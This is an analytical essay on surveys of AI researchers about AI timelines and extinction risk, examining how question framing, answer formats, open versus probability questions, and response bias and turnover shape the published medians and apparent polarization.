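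Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why respondents gave later dates for full automation than for HLMI. They point out that only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Only the full-automation respondents first considered four specific jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates.

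A former AI Impacts employee considers further explanations in *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*. People who read about occupations may have imagined employers actually replacing their staff, despite the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Or "task" may suggest something narrow and well specified, or something purely mental, whereas occupations such as surgery also involve manual work. The former employee thinks the meaning of "task" is the most likely cause but finds none of the explanations completely satisfactory. One test would be whether people who happened to see harder example tasks gave later dates for HLMI.

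Commentators also disagree about which date to believe. thezvi considers 2047 reasonable, if a little late, and would use the 2116 figure only to compare with other years' answers to the same question. The former employee can't tell whether the typical researcher expects human-level AI in the foreseeable future or thinks it may never arrive.

The answer format has a large effect of its own. The organizers give half of the respondents a probability and ask how many years it will take to reach it. They give the other half a number of years and ask for the probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, includes the raw answers. The median answer was 20 years when respondents were asked how long it would take to reach a 50 percent chance of HLMI, and 50 percent when they were asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years.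 The median time to a 50 percent chance was therefore twice as long when respondents gave probabilities.

The most important result for polarization in the reanalysis is that answers to the two questions were distributed differently. Adamczewski fitted a curve to each person's answers and used it to estimate the probability they would give for particular years. For full automation by 2080 or by 2100, the probabilities formed two big clusters, one near zero and one near 100 percent, and Adamczewski calls opinion "extremely polarised". The probabilities for HLMI did not form a strongly two-peaked pattern in any year. The two groups were random samples of the same researchers, so the field looked split or not depending on whether the organizers asked about occupations or tasks.

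However, probabilities can form two clusters even when researchers aren't divided into camps. Suppose researchers' best-guess dates for full automation follow a bell curve centered on 2100 with a standard deviation of 40 years, and each researcher's own uncertainty about the date is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years. If everyone were asked for the chance of full automation by 2100, about 26 percent would say less than 10 percent, and another 26 percent would say more than 90 percent. Only about 10 percent would give an answer between 40 and 60 percent. The probabilities would cluster at both ends even though the dates have a single peak in the middle. With bell curves, this happens whenever best guesses vary more between people than each person's own uncertainty. If the two standard deviations are equal, the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent.

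Adamczewski's figures suggest that something like this happened. For full automation, the median answers for a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance were 40 and 100 years, so a typical person's own range covered a factor of 2.5. Between people, the 15th and 85th percentiles for the 50 percent date were 20 and 200 years, a factor of ten. For HLMI, the two ranges were about equally wide, at 5 to 50 years for a typical person and 7 to 50 years between people. The comparison is rough, because the medians do not describe any one person. A factor of ten is still a large disagreement about full automation, but it is compatible with a single broad spread of opinion about the date.

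The clusters also depend partly on the fitted curves. Respondents whose questionnaire specified the years gave no answers about full automation beyond 2073, so their probabilities for 2080 and 2100 are extrapolated from those curves.

### One in how many?

Respondents answer the extinction questions by typing a percentage. People who think in percentages tend to choose whole numbers between 0 and 100, so they are unlikely to give an answer as small as one in a million. In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute published evidence that asking for percentages could change the answers enormously.

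Researchers surveyed 912 American college graduates alongside a forecasting tournament for specialists. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first read ten examples of known probabilities, including the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. They then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median estimate was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

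The follow-up changed both the examples and the answer format, so we can't say how much each contributed. It is also unclear which answer is closer to what people believe. Percentages may push people's estimates too high, and a list of freak events may push them too low. The institute listed better ways to elicit low-probability forecasts among its topics for future research in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (the XPT was the tournament).

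Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, doubts that machine learning researchers would react in the same way. In the methods FAQ published by AI Impacts, she argues that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001 percent and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave answers such as 10 or 50 percent, which can hardly be attempts to express a tiny number. In ESPAI, those who have thought most about AI's effects give estimates similar to or somewhat higher than other respondents'. If examples of rare events reliably lowered people's estimates, this group's should be lower, since they have had more chances to come across such examples.

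These are good arguments that the percentage scale didn't produce the median of 5 percent, although they fall short of a direct test on ML authors. Grace also concedes that many of the answers of 0 and 1 percent might be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent. As Grace says, that makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean, but it does affect how far apart researchers are in log-odds. An answer of 1 percent has log-odds of −4.6, but if the person meant one in a million, the figure would be −13.8. The percentage format may therefore hide the difference between people who think extinction is unlikely and people who think it is practically impossible. A "1 in X" format could reveal that division if only the second group gave much smaller numbers.

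### Fifty percent and "no idea"

High answers have a similar problem. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin studied why so many people answer exactly 50 when surveys ask them to write down a probability. They concluded that many of them use the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty" to mean that they don't know. Fewer people answered 50 when the researchers showed them an explicit scale from 0 to 100 percent.

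ESPAI respondents type their probabilities into an empty box, a format that tends to produce a surplus of 50s. Suppose that four in every hundred respondents write 50 because they have no idea, but would have written 5 if pressed for a real estimate. Their answers alone would raise the mean by 1.8 points, as much as the difference that the 100-year deadline made. They would also add to a second peak at 50 in a chart, even though these respondents don't share a view about the risk. ML authors may be less prone to this than the general public, since many of them work with probabilities every day, but we can't tell from the published percentages which 50s were real estimates.

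Ready-made answer ranges do not solve the problem, because people without an opinion can choose the middle one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard to answer an adapted version of ESPAI's any-cause question by choosing a range. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range, compared with 5 percent among ML authors. The paper says that the audience's self-selection probably contributed to this difference, as did the answer ranges, an added remark about "unimpeded" AI advances and more than two years of AI progress. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from the format.

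### Which catastrophe, and under what conditions?

The outcome a question asks about, and the assumptions that come with it, can matter even more. A recent example is the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public for predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of that wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

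There the outcome is an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute asked for probabilities under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert answers were:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
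|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

So the assumed speed of progress changes the answer for 2100 by a factor of five and for 2030 by a factor of about twelve. The experts think faster progress is more dangerous, so this difference doesn't suggest inconsistency, as the gap between tasks and occupations does. In their written comments, both optimists and pessimists argued that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. The median expert also attributed about two thirds of the total risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow.

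Researchers can seem to disagree about danger because of an unstated assumption about the pace of AI progress. Suppose two researchers both accept the figures for 2100 of 2 percent under slow progress and 10 percent under rapid progress, and that these are the only possibilities. The first gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance, so their overall risk is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10, or 2.8 percent. The second gives it a 90 percent chance and arrives at 9.2 percent. If a survey collects only the overall figure, the second researcher looks more than three times as worried, though they agree about how dangerous each kind of progress would be. If it collects only the figure for rapid progress, both answer 10 percent, and the results don't show that they disagree about the pace of AI.

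The severity of the harm asked about matters at least as much. The LEAP experts gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. They gave only a 1 or 5 percent chance, depending on the scenario, to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by then. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything that large could happen. Experts who agree that AI will do serious harm can therefore still disagree about extinction if they expect people to respond differently to the first disasters.

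LEAP's 10 percent figure also doesn't confirm ESPAI's 10 percent median for loss of control, because the two surveys cover different outcomes. LEAP would count a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity and left the rest to rebuild, but ESPAI's direct questions would not. A permanent AI takeover without mass deaths would be disempowerment in ESPAI, but it falls outside LEAP's definition of a catastrophe.

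### Did the questions exaggerate the danger?

Some researchers think ESPAI's questions make the risk look bigger than it is. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objections of two of them. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined his 2023 invitation to participate. He liked some of the questions, but felt that many were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction and focused on "How much should we worry?" instead of careful risk analysis. He also pointed out that some questions require people to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and argued that almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions.

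Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. Van Erven complained that respondents had to speculate about extinction without being given a mechanism for it or a clear account of what the AI could do and when. Van Erven thinks such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems that AI is causing now.

Grace replied that it is important to find out whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace adds that policymakers have to rely on guesses about the future, and that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. This allows a test of Dietterich's complaint. If the wording of the questions prompts people to think of doom,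 those who first considered ordinary harms should give different answers from those who didn't.

ESPAI's existing results also provide partial tests. If assuming HLMI had inflated the answers, the mean should be higher on the question that includes that assumption, but in 2023 it was lower, at 9 percent compared with 16.2 percent for the any-cause question. The evidence on Van Erven's objection about mechanisms is mixed. Only the loss-of-control question names a mechanism, in general terms, and it drew higher estimates than the any-cause question. So a lack of detail does not seem to have raised the estimates, though a fully specified scenario might still lower them.

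Van Erven's objection is stronger when applied to disagreement among researchers. Two researchers who answer 1 and 20 percent may be thinking of different machines, dates and disasters. Grace concedes much of this. The FAQ lists the vagueness of the outcomes among the survey's main weaknesses, along with experts' inconsistent answers to differently framed questions. Some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their comments, and Grace warns that it can be misleading to report the results as the "risk of extinction". If one researcher is thinking mainly of literal extinction and another of permanent disempowerment, their answers can differ widely even if they would agree on the probability of each outcome.

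### Effects that could pass for polarization

Switching between ESPAI's three direct questions changes how worried researchers appear more than how divided they appear. The means differ by at most five points, and answers vary widely on every version. Comparing the any-cause median from one year with the loss-of-control median from another would make the estimate appear to double or halve, but that would not be evidence that the field had split.

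A framing effect is easier to mistake for a split in opinion when it affects some respondents differently from others. People who write 50% because they have no idea can create a false peak. A vaguely described outcome can also create one if some readers picture extinction and others a milder disaster. Percentages may hide a division between people who consider the risk small and people who consider it negligible. Questions that state when or how quickly AI will arrive hide disagreement about its pace. Questions that ask for the probability of an event by a fixed date can turn a broad range of expected dates into two clusters of answers.

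AI Impacts has mostly asked the same question in every survey, but that removes these problems only if the wording affects people the same way each time. It may not, because the subject has become much more familiar. If researchers know more about AI risk than they did in 2016, fewer may now write 50 to mean "no idea", and a peak at 50 could shrink without anyone changing a considered opinion. Researchers who read "extremely bad" after ChatGPT may also have had a different disaster in mind from those who read it in 2016.

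## Why does an open question find few researchers worried about extinction?

ESPAI's organizers name a catastrophe and ask how likely it is. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) instead asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3 percent of the answers concerned existential risk, meaning dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Less than a year earlier, the median ML author had put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". But UCL asked only for each researcher's greatest worry, and a researcher can take extinction seriously while worrying more about something else.

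### How UCL found its researchers

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) built their survey list for *What are AI researchers worried about?* from arXiv, an online archive where scientists post papers, often before peer review. They collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. These papers had 165,226 different authors. The team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and sent two reminders but offered no payment. Between June 20 and July 22, 2024, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analyzed 4,260 responses.

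This group is broader than ESPAI's ML authors. It includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, and an invitation didn't require a paper at a leading conference. Three quarters said their job mostly involves AI, and 77 percent worked at universities or research organizations. They came from 92 countries, although the questionnaire was only in English. The largest shares were in the United States (25 percent), the United Kingdom (11 percent) and China (8 percent).

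The team released its first results in March 2025 in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices*. The paper on researchers' worries followed in March 2026.

### What the 3 percent counts

Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 answered the open question. The team first tried software that sorts texts into topics, found it unhelpful, and then read the answers themselves. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories, or codes. After discussion, the team settled on 51 codes and gave each answer up to three. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

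The table shows the eight most common worries, followed by the five codes closest to extinction.

| Worry | Share of answers | What the code covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | People using AI to do harm on purpose |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers |
| Public understanding | 5.4% | Non-experts misunderstanding AI |
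| General societal impacts | 5.2% | Changes to relationships and social norms |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair outcomes |
| *Alignment and control* | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control |
| *Existential risk* | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| *Advanced AI* | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
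| *Safety* | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| *Disempowerment* | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

The topics' shares add up to about 137 percent because many answers cover more than one topic. The 3.4 percent for existential risk is therefore a share of answers, about 126 of them, and some of those respondents also mentioned other worries.

ESPAI's direct questions also cover disempowerment and loss of control. UCL's coders had one category for disempowerment and another for alignment and control, both separate from existential risk. Adding these two categories to existential risk gives at most 8.4 percent, since some answers may have more than one of the codes. The comparison is still rough because worries about control can concern today's systems. One respondent in the alignment and control category feared "making increasingly high-stakes decisions"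 with AI that might not be aligned with our interests, which could describe decisions in a hospital or a bank.

Some worries about extinction may also have been coded as something else. ESPAI's any-cause question would cover terrorists using AI to design a virus that killed everyone, but a UCL respondent's fear of terrorists with AI would probably have been coded as malicious use. Karanam notes that few respondents who worried about misuse described a specific case, so we can't tell how many had something that extreme in mind.

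Still, extinction is not the main worry under any reasonable grouping of the answers. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, about three times as many as mentioned extinction or loss of control, even by the broadest count. Sampling error matters little here, since the standard error of the 3.4 percent figure is 0.3 percentage points.

### Similar fears, different hopes

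The UCL team also asked respondents to tick possible harms and benefits on lists taken from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. According to Tech Brew (2025), the researchers' most common concerns were misinformation (77 percent), use of personal data without consent (65 percent), cybercrime (59 percent) and reduced social interaction (47 percent). The public had the same top three, but its fourth was worse customer service. The table combines figures from O'Donovan and colleagues with those in Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril*.

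| | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about misinformation | 77% | 68% |
| Worried about use of data without consent | 65% | 71% |
| AI has more benefits than risks | 54% | 13% |
| AI has more risks than benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

The comparison is between researchers worldwide and the public of one country, but the team found no substantial differences between the British researchers it surveyed and the rest.

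Answers also depend heavily on the question's format. When researchers chose from a list, 77 percent ticked misinformation, but only 8.8 percent mentioned it when they had to name their greatest worry unprompted. The second figure clearly leaves out many researchers who are concerned about misinformation. Likewise, the 3.4 percent for existential risk doesn't measure how many researchers are worried about it at all.

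### The case against asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues think ESPAI asks the wrong kind of question. They argue that asking respondents for a probability of extinction treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future, which working on AI does not give them. The question also fixes the subject in advance, so a researcher who thinks the real danger is the concentration of power in a few companies cannot say so in the answer. In their view, this approach "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty among AI researchers".

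O'Donovan and colleagues draw on an idea from the sociology of technology, that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. They think a few company leaders and famous scientists dominate the public debate about AI, and that the scientists who do the work have more varied and more ordinary concerns. They conclude that most researchers see AI as "normal technology", a phrase from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They also conclude that policymakers should concentrate on harms that already worry the public instead of speculating about future ones.

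A probability question can't show which dangers researchers would raise on their own. In the AI Impacts methods FAQ, Grace writes that researchers commonly seem to express more concern about issues other than extinction, though her evidence is anecdotal.

The complaint about diversity and uncertainty is weaker, because although a published median hides both, the individual answers show them. In 2023, 68 percent of ESPAI respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but Grace and colleagues found that 48 percent of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Those answers show uncertainty that respondents could not express by naming a single worry.

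In the UCL survey, 51 percent of respondents also agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, is inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed. The team didn't define AGI, so respondents may have had different things in mind. But many of those who named misinformation or jobs as their greatest worry presumably also expect machines that rival humans, which fits poorly with seeing AI as "normal technology". Those who think AGI is inevitable were much less likely to name hype than those who disagree (2 percent against 10). They were more likely to name existential risk or alignment, but only 5 percent did, against 1 percent of those who disagree.

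### One researcher, two answers

A speech recognition researcher might think there is a 5 percent chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction, and a 95 percent chance that faked recordings will swing an election in her country within ten years. If ESPAI's organizers asked her for the probability of extinction, she would write 5 percent. If the UCL team asked what one thing worries her most, she would write "deepfakes", which the coders would classify as misinformation. These answers are consistent, because the first is a probability and the second reflects salience, meaning how readily a subject comes to mind and how much it occupies her. Deepfakes are more salient to her because the harm is likely and near, and her own work may help someone make them.

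If every researcher were like her, the ESPAI median would be 5 percent and nobody in the UCL survey would name extinction. So a median of 5 percent is compatible with only 3 percent of researchers naming extinction.

A serious objection is that a researcher who really believes the 5 percent should have named extinction. Five percent of eight billion people is 400 million, so on a simple calculation of expected deaths, extinction should worry her far more than any election. She may not have named it because few people choose their worries by multiplying probabilities by death tolls, or because she has never thought much about the 5 percent and gave it only when someone asked. ESPAI offers some support for the second explanation. Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median for extinction or disempowerment was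 also 5 percent, so many researchers evidently give that figure without having thought much about the subject. The 3 percent from the open question is therefore compatible with the median, but it is also a reason to doubt that every 5 percent is a firmly held belief.

Respondents to ESPAI, the survey with the 5 percent median, also put misinformation at the top when asked about concern, much as UCL's respondents did. In 2023 the organizers asked 1,345 participants how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86 percent calling it a substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79 percent. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI whose goals were badly set came seventh in the organizers' ranking. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario can cause concern because it is likely,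 because it would be disastrous, or both, and that their ratings don't show which reason applies.

UCL's open question is hard to use for measuring polarization because people with very different views on extinction can give the same answer. Someone who considers extinction impossible might write "deepfakes", and so might someone who puts its probability at 20 percent. One respondent whose answer was categorized under malicious use wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", but most answers don't show what the respondent thinks about extinction. The two invented samples of ten researchers both have a median of 5 percent. If people named extinction only when they put its probability at 40 percent or more, nobody in sample A would name it and four people in sample B would. The share who name extinction might therefore help us estimate the size of the most worried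 group, but not whether everyone else is at 0 or 10 percent.

To connect the two measures properly, survey organizers would have to ask the same people both questions. They could then see what probability of extinction people who write "misinformation" typically give, and how high the probability has to be before people name extinction.

### Grace's criticisms of the survey

In the FAQ, which AI Impacts published before the 2026 paper, Grace argues that UCL's methods were worse than ESPAI's in most relevant ways. She gives UCL's response rate as 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for ESPAI in 2023. She also objects that the UCL team selected the survey population itself and was not transparent about it, did not appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and apparently excluded 20 percent of the completed surveys.

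O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the UCL survey. Grace's figure differs because it matches the 4,260 analyzed responses as a share of invitations. ESPAI still had a higher completion rate. About 14 percent of the people it contacted reached the last question, while about 5 percent of the people UCL invited finished the survey.

The 2026 paper replies directly to Grace's FAQ only in a footnote, which calls it "an interesting response". But the paper does answer some of her points. It describes how the team built its list, although the team calls the result a "purposive, convenience" sample, meaning one chosen because it was useful and within reach. It also explains that the team kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form. That rule would account for the 1,058 missing responses, and there is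 no obvious reason why forgetting to click "yes" would be related to a particular view of extinction.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that ESPAI's list leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. Because UCL used arXiv, people who publish there were more likely to be invited.

Non-response is the most serious of Grace's points, and the UCL team accepts that some self-selection is likely. If researchers whose greatest worry is extinction were only half as likely as others to take part, their true share would be about 6.6 percent instead of 3.4 percent. For their true share to be 25 percent, they would have to be less than one-ninth as likely as others to take part. Grace's criticisms are good reasons to doubt the exact figure, but not the finding that few researchers name extinction first.

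### Only one summer

The UCL team asked its open question once, so the answers can't show whether extinction has become more or less salient to researchers. ESPAI can't supply the missing earlier figure, because it asks something else of a different group. Going from 5 percent in 2023 to 3 percent in 2024 is not a decline. (AI Impacts has in fact now released results from ESPAI's 2024 round, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but its announcement gives no probabilities of extinction.)

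The answers are also more than two years old. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This result is about policy, so it can't be compared with the 3 percent, but it is a reason not to assume researchers would name the same worries today.

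Repeating the UCL question would help, provided the coders applied the same categories in the same way. Even then, a change would be hard to interpret because the question asks for only one worry. If layoffs led many more researchers to name jobs, the share naming extinction could fall even if nobody thought extinction any less likely.

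## Do the surveys track changed minds or changes in who answers?

In 2023, 85 percent of the ML authors that AI Impacts could reach did not take part in its survey, and nobody knows how they would have answered. If their views differ from those of the people who replied, the published figures are biased. If that difference has grown or shrunk since 2016, it could create a false trend in the survey results or hide a real change in opinion.

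For the mean, the error is easy to write down:

error = share who did not respond × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

If non-respondents would have averaged 6 points lower than respondents, the published mean would be too high by 5.1 points (0.85 × 6) at the 2023 response rate of 15 percent, and by 4.7 points at the 2016 rate of 21 percent. The fall in the response rate would therefore raise the published mean by only about 0.4 points on its own. A false trend is more likely to come from a change in the gap between respondents and non-respondents, which no one can observe directly.

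Researchers have therefore looked for indirect evidence. For three of the four surveys, they used public sources such as academic websites to compare people who replied with people who did not.

| Survey | Response rate | Less likely to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | Women; highly cited researchers; people with more years in the field |
| 2019 | 20% | Highly cited researchers; people outside academia |
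| 2022 | 17% | – |
| 2023 | 15% | Women; highly cited researchers; people in industry; people who studied in Asia |

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, saw no sign of worrying bias in the 2019 survey. Grace and colleagues were more guarded about the 2016 survey, because they could rule out a large bias only from the characteristics they had measured. Opinions about extinction are among the unmeasured characteristics, since academic websites rarely mention them.

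A response rate of 15 percent is not unusual. AI Impacts cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 percent. Based on that analysis, the expected rate for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people would be only about 10 percent.

### Who answers a stranger's email?

Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored a survey invitation in 2023. She told Scientific American that she generally doesn't reply when strangers email her to ask for more work. She expects such surveys to attract people with less email to deal with, who tend to be junior, and people "keen to have their voices heard".

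She is right that senior researchers reply less. In 2023, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person on the list. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority makes little difference to the answers. Among all participants, 58 percent gave an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI a probability of at least 5 percent, compared with 59 percent of those with more than 1,000 citations. The figure was lower, at 48 percent, among people with twenty or more years in their field, so more replies from veterans might lower the estimates slightly.

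Mitchell's complaint that ESPAI leaves out the AI ethics conferences FAccT and AIES is about who gets invited rather than who responds. Every round has left these conferences out, so their absence can't have created a trend. It could hide a division, though, if people who publish there have very different views on extinction risk from other AI researchers, and ESPAI can't show whether they do.

Her remark about people who want to be heard matters more for polarization than for the median. Suppose 20 percent of researchers would answer 0, 60 percent would answer 5 and 20 percent would answer 50, and those at either end are twice as likely to take part as those in the middle. The median reply is still 5, but the two ends make up 57 percent of the replies instead of 40 percent, and the standard deviation rises from 18.6 to 21.3 points, so the field looks more divided than it is.

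### Do worried researchers reply more often?

Critics mostly suspect that worried researchers take part and skeptical ones decline. Some skeptics have declined. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran their survey in 2012 and 2013, a conference speaker told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." In 2023, Thomas Dietterich declined to take ESPAI after reading the questions.

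In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom tried the most direct test by going back to people who had not replied. They picked 28 of them at random and pressed them by personal email. The three who answered all expected HLMI earlier than the average for their group, though the worry had been that non-respondents would expect it later. Three people are too few to settle the question, and the comparison covered only dates, not risk.

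AI Impacts has instead tried to keep people from deciding whether to respond based on the topic. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The $50 payment should also attract people with no particular interest in extinction, and in a pilot, those offered money replied at a much higher rate. In 2022 Katja Grace tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about extinction. The response rates were similar, although she says this was not a careful experiment. Recipients could still have guessed the topic, since the emails named some of the organizers and linked to earlier rounds, which had received a lot of publicity.

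About 95 percent of people who answered at least one question in the 2023 survey finished it. If questions about extinction had put many people off, more should have quit when they reached those questions.

That figure leaves out another 492 people who left without answering anything, 15 percent of everyone who opened the questionnaire. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction, so many probably left for reasons unrelated to it. But if all 492 had stayed and given an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of zero, the share of people answering at least 5 percent would have fallen from 58 to 49 percent, and the median would have been just under 5 percent.

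The best evidence against a large bias is that the median was also 5 percent among participants who had given the subject little thought. Few of them can have joined because they were worried about extinction. Only 10.3 percent of all participants had given the subject a great deal of thought, so the median would be the same without the researchers who specialize in extinction risk or campaign about it.

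A milder kind of selection is still possible, because someone who has never thought about extinction can find the question ridiculous on first seeing it and leave the survey. A fairly small difference in response rates could move the median. If half of the ML authors on the 2023 list would have answered 5 percent or more, a response rate of 17.4 percent in that half and 12.7 percent in the other would produce the published 58 percent. Comparing citations and employers might not reveal such a difference.

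Bringing the median down to zero would take a much larger difference in response rates. At least 64 percent of participants gave the worst outcome some probability. If the true share were only half, those people would have needed a response rate of at least 19 percent, compared with 11 percent for people who answer zero. The exact 5 percent figure is therefore sensitive to who responds, but the finding that a typical ML author does not rule out catastrophe is fairly solid.

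In 2024, AI Impacts added a link that let people say why they were declining. Only twelve people out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them feared what such research might lead to, such as calls to slow AI down. On this thin evidence, Grace says that opinions could account for about 10 percent of refusals, though she thinks the true figure is lower. Suppose it was 10 percent in 2023, all of those people would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents. Including all the non-respondents would then lower the share answering at least 5 percent from 58 to 53 percent and leave the median unchanged.

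All of this evidence concerns the middle of the distribution, and differences in who responds could distort the upper end more. Grace thinks that people who work on extinction risk are probably more likely to take part, and people who have thought more about the subject tend to give higher estimates. If the 10.3 percent of respondents with a special interest were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up only 5.4 percent of ML authors. The survey would then overstate the number of very worried researchers and the size of any second peak, even if the median were right. To test for this, surveyors could pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the extra recruits answer differently, which AI Impacts lists as a possible improvement.

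### Women and people who studied in Asia

In 2023, women were 66 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. They generally expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI, good or bad, so their underrepresentation makes the field look slightly more divided than it is. The effect must be small because only about one in ten ML authors is a woman. Even if women's average estimate of the risk were 10 points lower than men's, raising their share of the sample from 7 to 10 percent would lower the overall mean by only 0.3 points.

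People who did their first degree in Asia were 84 percent as likely to take part as the average person on the list. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for people who studied in North America or Europe, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Their lower participation therefore probably reduced the survey's estimates of the risk, whereas critics suspect that response bias raised them.

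### A trend without a change of mind

Even if everyone had replied, the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI surveys would have covered mostly different people. The organizers wrote to only half of the NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2022, so the full list must have had about 8,500 people. Even if all 1,634 authors from the 2016 list had published at those conferences again, they would have made up less than a fifth of the 2022 list.

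This turnover can produce a trend even if nobody changes their answer, for example if the field has one group that averages 5 percent on the extinction question and another that averages 25 percent.

1. In the first survey, the less worried group makes up 80 percent of the sample. The mean is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25, or 9 percent.
2. By the second survey, newcomers have reduced that group to 50 percent of the sample. The mean is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 25, or 15 percent.

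The mean has risen by 6 points, although no individual has become more worried. If everyone gives exactly their group's average, the standard deviation also rises, from 8 to 10 points. The group that was a small minority is now as large as the other, so the field really is more polarized in this case. But it would be wrong to say that researchers changed their minds, or to look for an event that persuaded them.

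An analyst who knows each person's group can undo the effect by reweighting. If the analyst weights the second survey's answers as though the groups still made up 80 and 20 percent of the sample, the mean goes back to 9. This works only for groups the organizers recorded. They can reweight by region or employer, but not by temperament or reasons for entering the field.

Among respondents whose region of undergraduate study is known, the share from Asia rose from about 33 percent in 2016 to about 39 percent in 2023. If respondents from Asia gave estimates averaging 10 points higher than everyone else's, that shift would raise the overall mean by about half a point, so it can't have hidden or created a large trend.

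The most visible change in who was surveyed came in 2023, when recruitment expanded from two publication venues to six. Grace and colleagues compared the 1,895 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with the 1,375 who had not, and found that the two groups' forecasts for most individual tasks differed by less than six months. The largest gap was 6.3 years, for the full automation of labor, which is small relative to a forecast 93 years away. The comparison leaves out extinction, but they also say that the NeurIPS and ICML participants' opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

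The new venues are a poor explanation for the fall in the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023. About 58 percent of the 2023 participants came from the two original venues. If they had still averaged 14 percent, the rest would have had to average only about 2 percent for the overall mean to fall to 9 percent.

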